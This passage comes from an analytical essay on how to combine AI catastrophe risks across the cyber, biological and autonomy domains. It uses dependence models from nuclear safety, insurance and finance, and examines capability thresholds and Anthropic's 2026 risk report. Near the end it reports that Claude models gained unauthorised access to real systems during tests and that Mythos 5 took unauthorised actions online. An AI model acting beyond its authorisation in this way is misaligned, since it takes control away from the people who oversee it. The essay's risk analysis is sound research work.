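Estimates for pairs of catastrophes help a great deal. Suppose experts can't say how likely all three catastrophes are together but agree on the 3.25% pair risks from the driver case. The chance of all three must then lie between 0 and 3.25%, so the formulas give a total between 20.25% and 23.5% and a joint risk between 3.25% and 9.75%. Engineers have used this approach for decades. In *Bounds for the Probability of a Union*, Platz (1982) surveyed ways of calculating such limits from pairs for a Nordic reactor safety project, where the events were failures in a fault tree, a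 diagram of how faults combine to cause an accident. AI specialists would probably find it easier to estimate three pair risks than to describe the dependence between all the domains at once.

### What the Delphi figures add up to

The limits can be applied to the Delphi study, whose experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, has published the wording of the question. It named one risk at a time, so the answers contain no information about how the risks depend on each other.

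The highest figure was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", so the total can't be lower than that. (The total in the main example is also 21.5%, by coincidence.) The total would be exactly 21.5% if no other catastrophe ever happened without a dangerous-capabilities one. Even this minimum is uncertain, since Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the figure.

Each of the 18 risks is at least 10%, so if they were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, and the total would be at least 85%. Using the exact figures for the five most severe risks and 10% for the other 13 raises that minimum to 91%. The upper limit is 100%, because the 18 figures add up to more than that.

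A range from 21.5% to 100% is too wide to be much use, and neither 21.5% nor 85% is a plausible best guess. The 21.5% figure assumes full overlap, which is hard to believe because the list includes environmental harm. The experts linked that harm to the energy that large models use, and there is little reason for it to happen only alongside a weapons disaster. The 85% figure assumes independence, which is at least as hard to believe because the categories overlap.

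Another reason to expect a total below the independent one is that the published figures are averages over experts who disagree. Suppose half the experts give each of the 18 risks a 1% chance and the other half give each a 19% chance. The average is 10% for every risk. If each expert also thinks the risks are independent, the first group's total is 17% and the second group's is 98%, for an average of 57%. Applying the formula to the averaged figures gives 85%. Disagreement has the same effect as a shared driver, except that the risks depend on whether the worried half is right instead of whether a model leaks.

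Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could calculate a total for each expert and then average the totals. Each total would cover only the risks that the expert rated and would still require an assumption about dependence between the risks, but the method would avoid this error.

The range is narrower for the hazards that matter most here. The experts gave "Weapons and cyberattacks" 21.0% and AI pursuing its own goals about 17%. The chance of at least one of these is between 21% and 38%, or 34% if they are independent. With these estimates, uncertainty about dependence changes the total by less than a factor of two, which is much less than the gap between the Delphi panel and the forecasting tournaments.

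The assumption about overlap also affects how much safeguards seem to achieve. With pragmatic safeguards, the experts' highest figures fell to about 12%, which is also the minimum total if the risks fully overlap. If all 24 risks are independent, the minimum total falls only from 93% to about 80%. Someone could therefore use the same expert answers to argue that safeguards nearly halve the risk, by assuming full overlap, or that they are hopeless, by assuming independence.

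### Which figure to use for which decision

None of these measures is the right one for every purpose.

| Decision | Measure | If independent | With the shared driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the overall danger acceptable? | Total risk | 27.1% | 21.5% |
| How much average harm is at stake? | Expected number or expected harm | 0.3 catastrophes | 0.3 catastrophes |
| How often will crises coincide? | Joint risk | 2.8% | 7.2% |
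| What should the other domains expect after a first catastrophe? | Updated domain estimate | 10% | 32.5% |

Total risk is the natural measure for a limit on what society will accept. A regulator who cares about the total has to limit it directly, because a separate limit on each risk can still leave the total much higher. MIT notes on the study's website that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and Saeri and colleagues cite guidelines for dam safety in support. If all 24 risks in the study were at 9.9%, each would be below that level, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 92% if they were independent.

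However, a limit on the total alone can favor a case with a higher joint risk. In the main example, a regulator who accepts a total of up to 25% would reject the independent case but approve the case with the shared driver, where the joint risk is more than twice as high. It would be sensible to limit the joint risk too.

Expected harm is better for comparing hazards or deciding how much to spend, since catastrophes differ in size. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on it, adding up the extra harm from each route of attack. The sum is valid even if the routes are closely linked. For automated AI research, which has no harm pathway of its own but could make several other risks worse, they instead propose watching for a break in the pace of AI progress. This seems sensible for a shared driver, because dividing its effects among separate hazards would be difficult and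 could easily lead to double counting.

However, the dependence does not affect expected harm, just as it didn't with the coins, unless two crises at once do more damage than the same two would separately.

For a catastrophe that humanity could not survive, total risk is nearly all that matters. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term as the cumulative risk of an existential catastrophe. According to the entry, people can compare risks by their share of this total because they assume that the risks differ in probability and not in severity. That is reasonable for extinction and permanent collapse, since both are incomparably worse than a good future. Humanity can also go extinct only once, so if the domain estimates are fixed, it is better for the risks to coincide.

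Most catastrophes in the three domains are not like that. A winter blackout and a pandemic kill very different numbers of people, and a country could suffer both and recover. For these, an analyst should report the total risk, the joint risk and the expected harm together with the assumed chance of the driver.

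## Choosing a dependence model when data are thin

The main example gives exact numbers for the shared driver. But in practice nobody has seen an AI catastrophe in any of the three domains, let alone two in the same period, so an analyst must estimate the dependence using a model and a good deal of judgement. Nuclear engineers, insurers and bankers have faced the same problem for decades, with mixed success. Their models all take the estimate for each domain as given and add an assumption about how often the catastrophes coincide.

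### A shared driver

The main example uses the shared-driver model, which takes a weighted average of the risk with the driver and the risk without it. The domain estimates fix three of the model's seven parameters, leaving four to estimate: the chance that the driver occurs and the risk in each of the three domains if it does.

The model fails if the analyst picks the wrong driver, and evidence about pairs of catastrophes may not reveal the mistake. Suppose the real driver has only a 5% chance of arriving but is much more dangerous, giving each domain a 75% risk if it arrives and 6.6% if it doesn't. Each domain's risk is still 10% and each pair of catastrophes still has a 3.25% chance, as in the main example, but the chance of all three is 2.2% instead of 1.3%. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the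 arrows in a Bayesian network are a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully.

### Common causes in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has several backup generators so that it can cope if one fails. If each of two generators fails 1% of the time, independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands. But the same mechanic may have made the same mistake on both. The *beta-factor model* assumes that a fraction β of each component's failure probability *p* comes from a common cause that disables every component at once. For *n* components:

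chance that all fail ≈ β × *p* + ((1 − β) × *p*)ⁿ

With a β of 0.1, both generators fail about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once.

The beta-factor model needs only one new number, β, however many components there are. But it assumes that a common cause, when it occurs, makes every component fail. In the main example, a β of 0.27 gives the correct 3.25% chance for each pair of catastrophes, but it puts the chance of all three at 2.7%, twice the figure from the shared-driver calculation. A leaked AI model makes catastrophes more likely without guaranteeing any of them, so the beta-factor model overestimates the chance that all three happen.

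Engineers can fix this by separately estimating the share of failure events that involve one component, two, three and so on. For a group of four emergency generators that fail while running, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts the shares for one, two, three and four generators at 98.7%, 0.7%, 0.5% and 0.2%. In the main example with the shared driver, the equivalent shares for one, two and three catastrophes are 67%, 27% and 6%. The NRC can estimate its shares from records of joint failures, but AI analysts have no such records.

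Dependence is easy to misjudge even when records exist. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reviews 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021 and finds only ten that affected similar components in different reactors at one site. Some of the agency's models had assumed that parts in neighbouring reactors were as likely to fail together as parts within one reactor. The paper concludes that this overstated the risk and recommends cutting the relevant parameters to a tenth of their value until better research is available. For one plant, that lowers the estimated probability that all four generators fail from 46 to 4.6 in a million. The paper also recommends trying other values, because some causes, such as ice in the water intakes, can affect two reactors as severely as one.

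### From one reactor to the whole site

Engineers also made the opposite mistake. Before 2011, they mostly assessed one reactor at a time, although most nuclear sites have several. That year, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Even if every single-reactor estimate had been correct, engineers could not have calculated the probability of a triple meltdown from those estimates alone. OECD NEA's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* notes that such accidents can also strain shared equipment and emergency response resources, and that people in the field have since been asking whether single-reactor assessments are enough.

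The NRC released its first study of the combined risk from a whole site, *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 8)* (2025), as a draft for comment 14 years after Fukushima. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, describe how the team handled two nearly identical reactors. The team first listed events that could affect both, such as a loss of grid power, a fire or an earthquake. It then looked for further links only for those events and found few. The reactors mainly shared switchyards, an alternative power source and some emergency water supplies.

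The team then gave each remaining link a coupling factor *c* between 0 and 1. If an event hits both reactors and damages the core of one, the chance of core damage in the other is:

*c* + *P* − *c* × *P*

Here *P* is the chance of damage in the second reactor if the event is the only thing connecting it to the first. The team set *c* at 0.2 for most common-cause failures and at 1 for some operator actions and many earthquake failures.

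This formula also works for AI domains. If *P* is the 10% biological estimate and *c* is 0.25, the biological risk after a cyber catastrophe is 32.5%, as in the main example. If *c* is 0.2, the risk is 28%. When two domains have the same estimate, *c* equals the correlation between the catastrophes.

AI analysts could adopt the NRC's procedure but not its values of *c*, because two copies of one reactor have little in common with a power grid and a pathogen. They could begin with the few events that would affect every domain, such as a leaked model, and look for further links only there. Cooper and Kuritzky also give good reasons to keep the calculation simple. Their team had found few links, had limited software for large models, and had little basis for estimating dependence between reactors. It chose cautious, generic factors, and early calculations suggested that a more elaborate treatment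 of earthquakes would not be worth the effort.

### Correlation matrices in insurance

Insurers need to know how much money to hold in case several kinds of loss arrive together. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, a typical insurer calculates the reserve it needs to survive a one-in-200-year loss from each type of risk, then combines the reserves with a table of correlations. For reserves *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃:

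total reserve = √(*L*₁² + *L*₂² + *L*₃² + 2*ρ*₁₂*L*₁*L*₂ + 2*ρ*₁₃*L*₁*L*₃ + 2*ρ*₂₃*L*₂*L*₃)

Each *ρ* is the correlation between two risks. Most correlations between the main categories in the standard formula are 0.25, which is also the value in the main example. At that value, three reserves of $100 billion combine to $212 billion, compared with $173 billion if the correlations were 0 and $300 billion if they were 1.

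The analyst needs one correlation for each pair of risks, and people who estimate them one at a time can easily give impossible values. If one catastrophe has a 10% chance and another has a 1% chance, their correlation can't exceed about 0.30, even if the rarer one never happens without the other. An expert who suggests 0.5 because the two seem "moderately" linked has gone above that limit.

A bigger problem is that the square-root formula suits losses that follow a bell curve, and catastrophes either happen or don't. Suppose each catastrophe in the main example costs $100 billion and a government wants enough money for all but the worst 0.5% of periods. With the shared driver, all three catastrophes happen in 1.3% of periods, so the government needs $300 billion. If each pair were just as likely to happen together but all three never did, $200 billion would be enough. The formula gives $212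 billion in both cases.

### Copulas and the 2008 crisis

A *copula* is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. For three catastrophes with domain estimates *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃:

chance of all three = *C*(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃)

As Touzet and colleagues explain, a copula *C* keeps the individual risks separate from the dependence between them and doesn't require a causal theory. Multiplying the risk estimates treats the domains as independent, while taking the smallest estimate assumes the catastrophes coincide as often as the estimates allow.

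The best-known type is the Gaussian copula, which gives each domain a hidden score drawn from a bell curve and correlates the scores. A catastrophe happens in a domain when its score lands in the top 10%. In the main example, a correlation of 0.50 between the hidden scores gives the right chance of both catastrophes in each pair, while the correlation between the catastrophes themselves is still 0.25. The chance of all three is then 1.6%.

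The analyst has to choose a type of copula as well as its correlations, and that choice matters most for rare events. With the hidden correlation at 0.50, the Gaussian copula gives these chances of a second catastrophe after a first:

| Domain estimate | Chance of a second catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

As the catastrophes get rarer, this chance falls towards zero. With another common type, the Student *t* copula, it levels off at about 25% for the same correlation and a typical setting. The two can fit everyday data about equally well and still give different probabilities for disasters. Touzet and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing a suitable copula as a drawback, and for AI catastrophes there isn't even everyday data to fit.

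Banks learned about this problem at great expense. In the early 2000s they bundled mortgages and mortgage bonds into securities and sold them in slices. The safest slices lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted together, so their risk resembled the chance that all three catastrophes happen in the main example. In 2000 the statistician David Li had proposed modeling joint defaults with a Gaussian copula. The method spread quickly, partly because it could reduce the dependence among many loans to a single correlation.

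Much of the available data came from years when US house prices were rising. When prices fell across the country, defaults rose together, and many slices with top credit ratings lost much of their value. Such an error could be large in the main example, where the chance of all three catastrophes is 0.1% if they are independent but could be as high as 3.25% with a correlation of only 0.25.

The Gaussian copula probably gets too much of the blame for the 2008 financial crisis. Many of the loans were worse than the banks assumed, and the agencies that rated the securities were paid by the firms selling them. Falling house prices also made each borrower more likely to default and made defaults more likely to coincide. A better copula would have corrected only the estimate of how often defaults coincide. Similarly, if AI analysts leave a possible leak out of their risk estimates for each domain,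 a better dependence model would not correct those estimates.

### What pair risks leave open

In every row of this table except the first, each domain estimate is 10%, each pair risk is 3.25% and each correlation is 0.25.

| Dependence assumption | All three | Joint risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent domains | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Never all three together | 0% | 9.75% | 20.25% |
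| Shared driver (main example) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 21.5% |
| Gaussian copula | 1.6% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| Rarer, stronger driver | 2.2% | 5.4% | 22.4% |
| Beta-factor model | 2.7% | 4.3% | 23.0% |
| Never exactly two | 3.25% | 3.25% | 23.5% |

Catastrophes occur alone or in pairs in the "never all three" case, and alone or all together in the "never exactly two" case. Even an expert who knew all three correlations exactly could not tell which case was right. The choice hardly affects the total risk, which is between 20% and 24% in all six models with the same pair risks. But the joint risk varies by a factor of three across these models, and the chance of all three catastrophes can be as low as zero.

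Three domains require only one more estimate, the probability of an autonomy catastrophe given that cyber and biological catastrophes have both happened in the same period. Multiplying it by the pair risk gives the chance of all three. This conditional probability is 39% with the shared driver and 84% in the beta-factor model, a gap large enough that experts might well have a view on it even if they could not choose between two copulas.

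### One simple model or several?

The number of extra questions grows quickly because a model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper. Even 45 perfect answers would not fully describe how the ten parameters combine. If the parameters are yes-or-no events, a full description takes 1,023 numbers, and the individual probabilities and pairs supply only 55.

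Most AI risk models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Jackson and colleagues still don't conclude that everyone should add correlations. Each correlation requires another guessed number, and the uncertainty in the guesses can defeat the purpose of adding them. Workshop participants also worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when evidence is sparse, which they saw as a strong practical reason to use fewer parameters.

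The NRC reached a similar conclusion about backup pumps that have different motors but similar parts. These pumps can fail together, as happened in a 1998 case. The NRC still recommends leaving this dependence out of the standard calculation and treating it as an uncertainty, because with so little data, including it would probably add more uncertainty than benefit.

How simple a model can be depends on what it is for. The dependence assumption affects the total risk much less than disagreement about the domain estimates does, so anyone who only wants the total is better off working on those estimates. A model of the joint risk, or of the chance of all three catastrophes, needs to include some dependence. In the main example, assuming independence gives less than half the correct joint risk and a thirteenth of the correct chance of all three.

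Many workshop participants preferred to keep several models side by side, as climate scientists and epidemiologists already do. Those fields sometimes average the results, giving more weight to models that have predicted well. Models with different assumptions are more credible when they agree, and their disagreements show which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues add that models can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree about which measure would reduce it most.

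This seems right, with two reservations. First, there is no good way to set the weights, because nobody can score a model of AI catastrophes on past catastrophes the way weather forecasters can check their models every day. Second, models can agree because they share a mistake. Comparing dependence models tests only their assumptions about dependence, not the domain estimates fed into them. If the analyst had fed every model in the table 2.5% domain estimates that ignored leaks, they would all have put the total between 5% and 7.5%, and all would have been wrong.

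For three AI domains, a shared-driver model with one or two drivers is probably the best main model. Specialists can estimate its inputs, such as the probability of a biological catastrophe after a leak, and analysts can then calculate the chance of all three catastrophes without further guesses. Running the independent model alongside it takes little extra work, and a coupling factor gives a quick check. Copulas make more sense for analysts who already have a full distribution of losses for each domain.

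### Reporting a range and comparing it with a limit

With each domain estimate held at 10%, an analyst could report a total risk of 20% to 27% and a joint risk of 3% to 10%, and state the assumption behind each end of both ranges. Assuming independence gives the top of the range for total risk and the bottom of the range for joint risk. Reporting only a total of 21.5% would omit most of this information.

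The report should also name the assumption that affects the result most. A simple way to find it is to change one input at a time. Here we lower and raise each input to the shared-driver model by half, which also changes the domain estimates.

| Input | Values tried | Total risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the driver arrives | 10% to 30% | 14.4% to 28.6% | 3.7% to 10.7% |
| Risk in each domain if it arrives | 20% to 60% | 15.6% to 24.6% | 2.2% to 13.1% |
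| Risk in each domain if it doesn't | 1.25% to 3.75% | 18.6% to 24.3% | 7.1% to 7.4% |

The total risk depends most on how likely the driver is, while the joint risk depends most on the driver's effects. Someone worried about simultaneous crises would therefore learn more from studying the effects of a leak than from refining estimates of how often leaks happen. Each assumption also needs a date. Most workshop participants thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should prompt an update without waiting for a scheduled review.

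A stress test can be used even when nobody can agree on the probability of the driver. Bank regulators, for example, specify a severe recession and check whether banks would survive it. The equivalent here is to assume that the leak has happened, which gives a total risk of 78% and a joint risk of 35%. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine fixed tests of this kind with assessments of the wider range of risks. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest and excludes probabilistic estimates from certification, on the grounds that nobody can verify them.

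Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare developers' risk estimates with limits set in advance. Regulators would then have to decide what those limits should cover. In *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) surveyed nuclear safety goals around the world and found that most numerical ones apply to each reactor separately. A common benchmark is one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. A site with eight reactors at that level can expect eight times as many such accidents as a site with one, but it still meets the benchmark. For large accidents, Britain's regulator instead calculates the risk for the whole site. Its basic level for an accident that kills 100 people is 1 in 100,000 per year, and its objective is 1 in 10 million. Adding a reactor therefore raises the site's total and leaves less room under the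 target.

AI capability thresholds resemble the reactor-by-reactor limits. If regulators allowed a 10% risk in each domain, the main example would pass all three checks even though its total risk is 21.5%. A limit on total risk would prevent this. Jackson and colleagues argue that a threshold may call for cautious, upper-end estimates, and the highest possible total is the sum of the domain estimates, here 30%. If the limit is above 30%, the developer passes without a dependence model.

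With a lower limit, such as 25%, the result depends on how often catastrophes coincide, and the regulator also needs a limit on joint risk. The cautious assumption is that catastrophes never coincide when estimating the total, but that they often do when estimating the joint risk. Cooper and Kuritzky could call full correlation between reactors in an earthquake conservative because they were estimating the chance of damage to both. The same assumption would lower an estimate of the chance of damage to at least one. In the main example, the cautious figure for joint risk is 9.75% if experts agree on the pair risks, and 15% if they agree only on the domain estimates.

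## Judging whether several danger thresholds fall in one release

A developer has to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. It can prepare for the cyber, biological and autonomy thresholds one at a time if models cross them a year apart, but if one new model crosses all three, its safety teams all have the same deadline.

### Thresholds and releases on one scale

Suppose an analyst can place all three thresholds on a single scale of general ability. Let *d* be the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds, and let *s* be the gain from one release to the next. A single release crosses every threshold if no earlier release landed between the lowest and the highest. When releases fall at random relative to the thresholds:

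chance that one release crosses them all = 1 − *d*/*s*, or 0 if *d* is larger than *s*

The same reasoning applies to a car parked beside a fence, where the posts are the releases and the two ends of the car are the lowest and highest thresholds. If the posts are 10 metres apart and a 4-metre car stops at a random spot, there is a 40% chance that a post is next to the car and a 60% chance that the car fits between two posts, in which case all the thresholds fall in one release.

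A third threshold between the other two doesn't change this chance. If *d* is smaller than *s*, at most one release can land between the outer thresholds, so at least two of the three thresholds must be crossed by the same release. Suppose each release gains one unit, and the cyber threshold is at 0, autonomy at 0.2 and biology at 0.5. There is a 50% chance that one release crosses all three. There is a 30% chance that one release crosses cyber and autonomy and the next crosses biology, and a 20% chance that one release crosses only cyber and the next crosses the other two.

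The distance between danger thresholds can be measured in doublings of METR's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. If the lowest and highest thresholds were half a doubling apart, steady progress would cover the gap in about 1.8 months.

| Time between releases | Gain per release | Chance of a shared release | Gap if not shared | Average gap |
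|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.28 doublings | 0% | 1 or 2 months | 1.8 months |
| 3.6 months | 1 doubling | 50% | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 6 months | 1.67 doublings | 70% | 6 months | 1.8 months |

The average gap between the first crossing and the last is 1.8 months in every row. With a release every six months, the thresholds fall in different releases only 30% of the time, but the gap is then six months, which averages out to 1.8 months. Smaller, more frequent releases therefore make the thresholds more likely to fall in different releases, but they don't increase the average time between crossings.

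More frequent releases make the gap between crossing the first and second thresholds more predictable. Suppose a safety team starts work on the second hazard only after a model crosses the first threshold. If the team needs a month, monthly releases always leave enough time, while six-monthly releases leave no time in 70% of cases. If it needs four months, monthly releases never leave enough time, while six-monthly releases do in 30% of cases.

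The formula also doesn't need the doubling time if the analyst measures everything in months. To find the chance that one release crosses both thresholds, the analyst divides the months steady progress would take between the thresholds by the months between releases, then subtracts the result from 1. Specialists may find it easier to guess that biology is "about two months behind cyber" than to place either one on a scale of software tasks.

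### Uneven releases

The size of a real step between releases is hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, a gain of 1.26 doublings, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would imply a gain of 0.69. If two thresholds are half a doubling apart, the chance that one release crosses both is 60% with the larger gain and 28% with the smaller. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 87%.

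Uneven steps also make a shared release more likely than the average step size suggests, because a big step covers more of the scale and is more likely to contain several thresholds. If gains alternate between 0.2 and 1.8 doublings, the average is one doubling, but the chance of a shared release is 65%, compared with 50% if every gain were one doubling.

Faster progress has a similar effect if companies keep the same release schedule. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the plausible range is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time falls from 7.2 months to 3.6 and releases still come every six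 months, the chance that one release crosses two thresholds half a doubling apart rises from 40% to 70%, and the average time between crossing them halves.

Competition, by contrast, makes it less likely that one release crosses both thresholds first. If three equally advanced companies each release a model every six months, evenly spaced, a new leading model appears every two months. The chance that the first model past one threshold is also the first past the other then falls from 70% to 10%. An analyst working on worldwide risk should use the two-month interval, although each company still has to plan for its own six-month interval.

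Companies also consider the thresholds when deciding when to release a model, and sometimes hold one back after it has crossed a threshold. If they keep improving the model during the delay, its release will be a bigger step up from the last public model, and that step may cross a second threshold too.

### Does a software scale work for biology?

The main weakness of this calculation is that it relies on a single scale. METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. The scale is probably good enough for cyber and for the parts of autonomy that depend on running software. It is much less convincing for biology, where someone may have to wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

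Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward a model for being right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR's November update included some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is biological, but both results show that a model with a long software time horizon can lack judgement that other work requires.

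An analyst who doesn't know where the biological threshold is should average the probabilities that it falls in the same release as the cyber threshold, not the distances between them. Suppose the biological threshold is equally likely to be at the same point as the cyber threshold or three doublings away. With a release every six months, the two are certain to fall together in the first case and can't in the second, so the chance is 50%. Putting the average distance of 1.5 doublings into the formula gives 10%, which is far too low.

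The software scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need for a task goes from two minutes to 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models are now well past that flat stretch, so the unevenness should matter less for future releases than for earlier ones.

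The problem with the longest tasks is limited data. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time is the most dependable number in this calculation. It moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change the 70% in the table only to between 67% and 73%. The position of each threshold is the least dependable, because one plausible error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error shifted all the horizons equally, *d* and *s* would stay the same. But if it affected only the higher threshold, it could add 1.2 doublings to the distance and cut the chance from 70% to zero.

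### What happened with Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether one general advance can raise several dangers at once. It arrived in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it broadly outperformed the earlier model.

The clearest jump was in cyber. Anthropic ran its models against about a thousand open-source software projects and graded the worst crashes they could cause, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the lowest two tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all against fully patched software.

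Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills and attributed them to general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. One objection is that, in AISI's tests, Mythos Preview seemed to improve much more in cyber than in software generally.

The two findings can both be right, because a full attack is a chain of steps. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into complete attacks. If an attack has ten steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A moderate general improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump on the tasks that matter most. The crash results fit this pattern, since basic crashes a little more than doubled while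 complete takeovers went from none to ten. This explanation is a guess, but the evidence for the jump doesn't come only from Anthropic's tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found a major advance in developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw.

The biological evidence is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the tests of the later Mythos 5 showed substantial help with biological work, while Anthropic emphasised the model's weaknesses in forming ideas and judging strategy. Anthropic still put strict filters on everything biological as a precaution under uncertainty, whereas in cyber it had seen the model take control of software.

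The cyber tests also raised concerns about autonomy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access. Mowshowitz puts the number of times a model had this unintended internet access at 141,006, so about one in 47,000 led to an incident. In a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took a series of unauthorised actions there.

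Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the rate is weak evidence of how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use. But the incidents required both hacking skill and a tendency to act beyond what people had authorised, and a single model had both. A cyber team assessing only the skill, or an autonomy team assessing only the behaviour, would have missed part of the danger.

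### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the period up to 15 July, was a chance to bring these concerns together. Its three main threat models are misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyber is not among them, although the most dramatic finding about Mythos was in cyber. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd.

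Anthropic rated each threat separately:

- Misalignment went from "very low" in February to "low", partly because of the recent cybersecurity incidents.
- Automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident than before. The best tests had become too easy, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains.
- Known chemical and biological weapons were at "low", and Anthropic decided that its "very low" rating in February had been wrong.
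- For novel weapons, Anthropic put a figure of 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, at the high end of its estimates.

The February correction concerned a failure of safeguards, not a model crossing a threshold. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. For those eleven months, the risk was higher than the company had thought, and a chart of model abilities would not have shown it.

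The novel-weapons figure comes closest to a domain estimate in these ratings. Anthropic gives each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each success a 5% to 20% chance of leading to use within a decade. Multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500 per actor, so ten actors would give the 1 in 50. Mowshowitz thinks several of these inputs are too low, particularly the chance that a large state would try if it expected to succeed.

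Within the misalignment threat model, Anthropic adds up the expected harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. But it never combines the three threat models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the other two are less formalised, which would make a combined calculation difficult.

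The report's "cross-cutting" section covers how Anthropic speeds up the rest of the industry, failures in its safety procedures, and the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, but it gives no combined risk estimate. Anthropic concludes there that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test. This is a kind of overall judgement, but nobody can check how it would change if the hazards were more closely linked.

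Outside review followed the same divisions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the report itself, but even a much deeper review of that section alone would not settle the question of combined risk.

Anthropic cited cybersecurity incidents as a reason to raise its misalignment rating, so it used judgement to account for dependence between the two domains. With a shared-driver model, the company would at least have had to consider whether the same incidents should also change its estimate for biology.

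The report also shows how much the choice of scale matters. Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model it was keeping for internal use. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. On a test built from real problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and that level. An analyst who took *s* from the general index would expect many more steps before the research threshold than one who took it from the research test.

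### Which thresholds have companies treated as crossed together?

A company can treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold for two reasons. In a *measured* crossing, tests show that the model has the dangerous ability. In a *precautionary* crossing, the company can't rule the ability out, or expects it soon, and acts as if the model had it.

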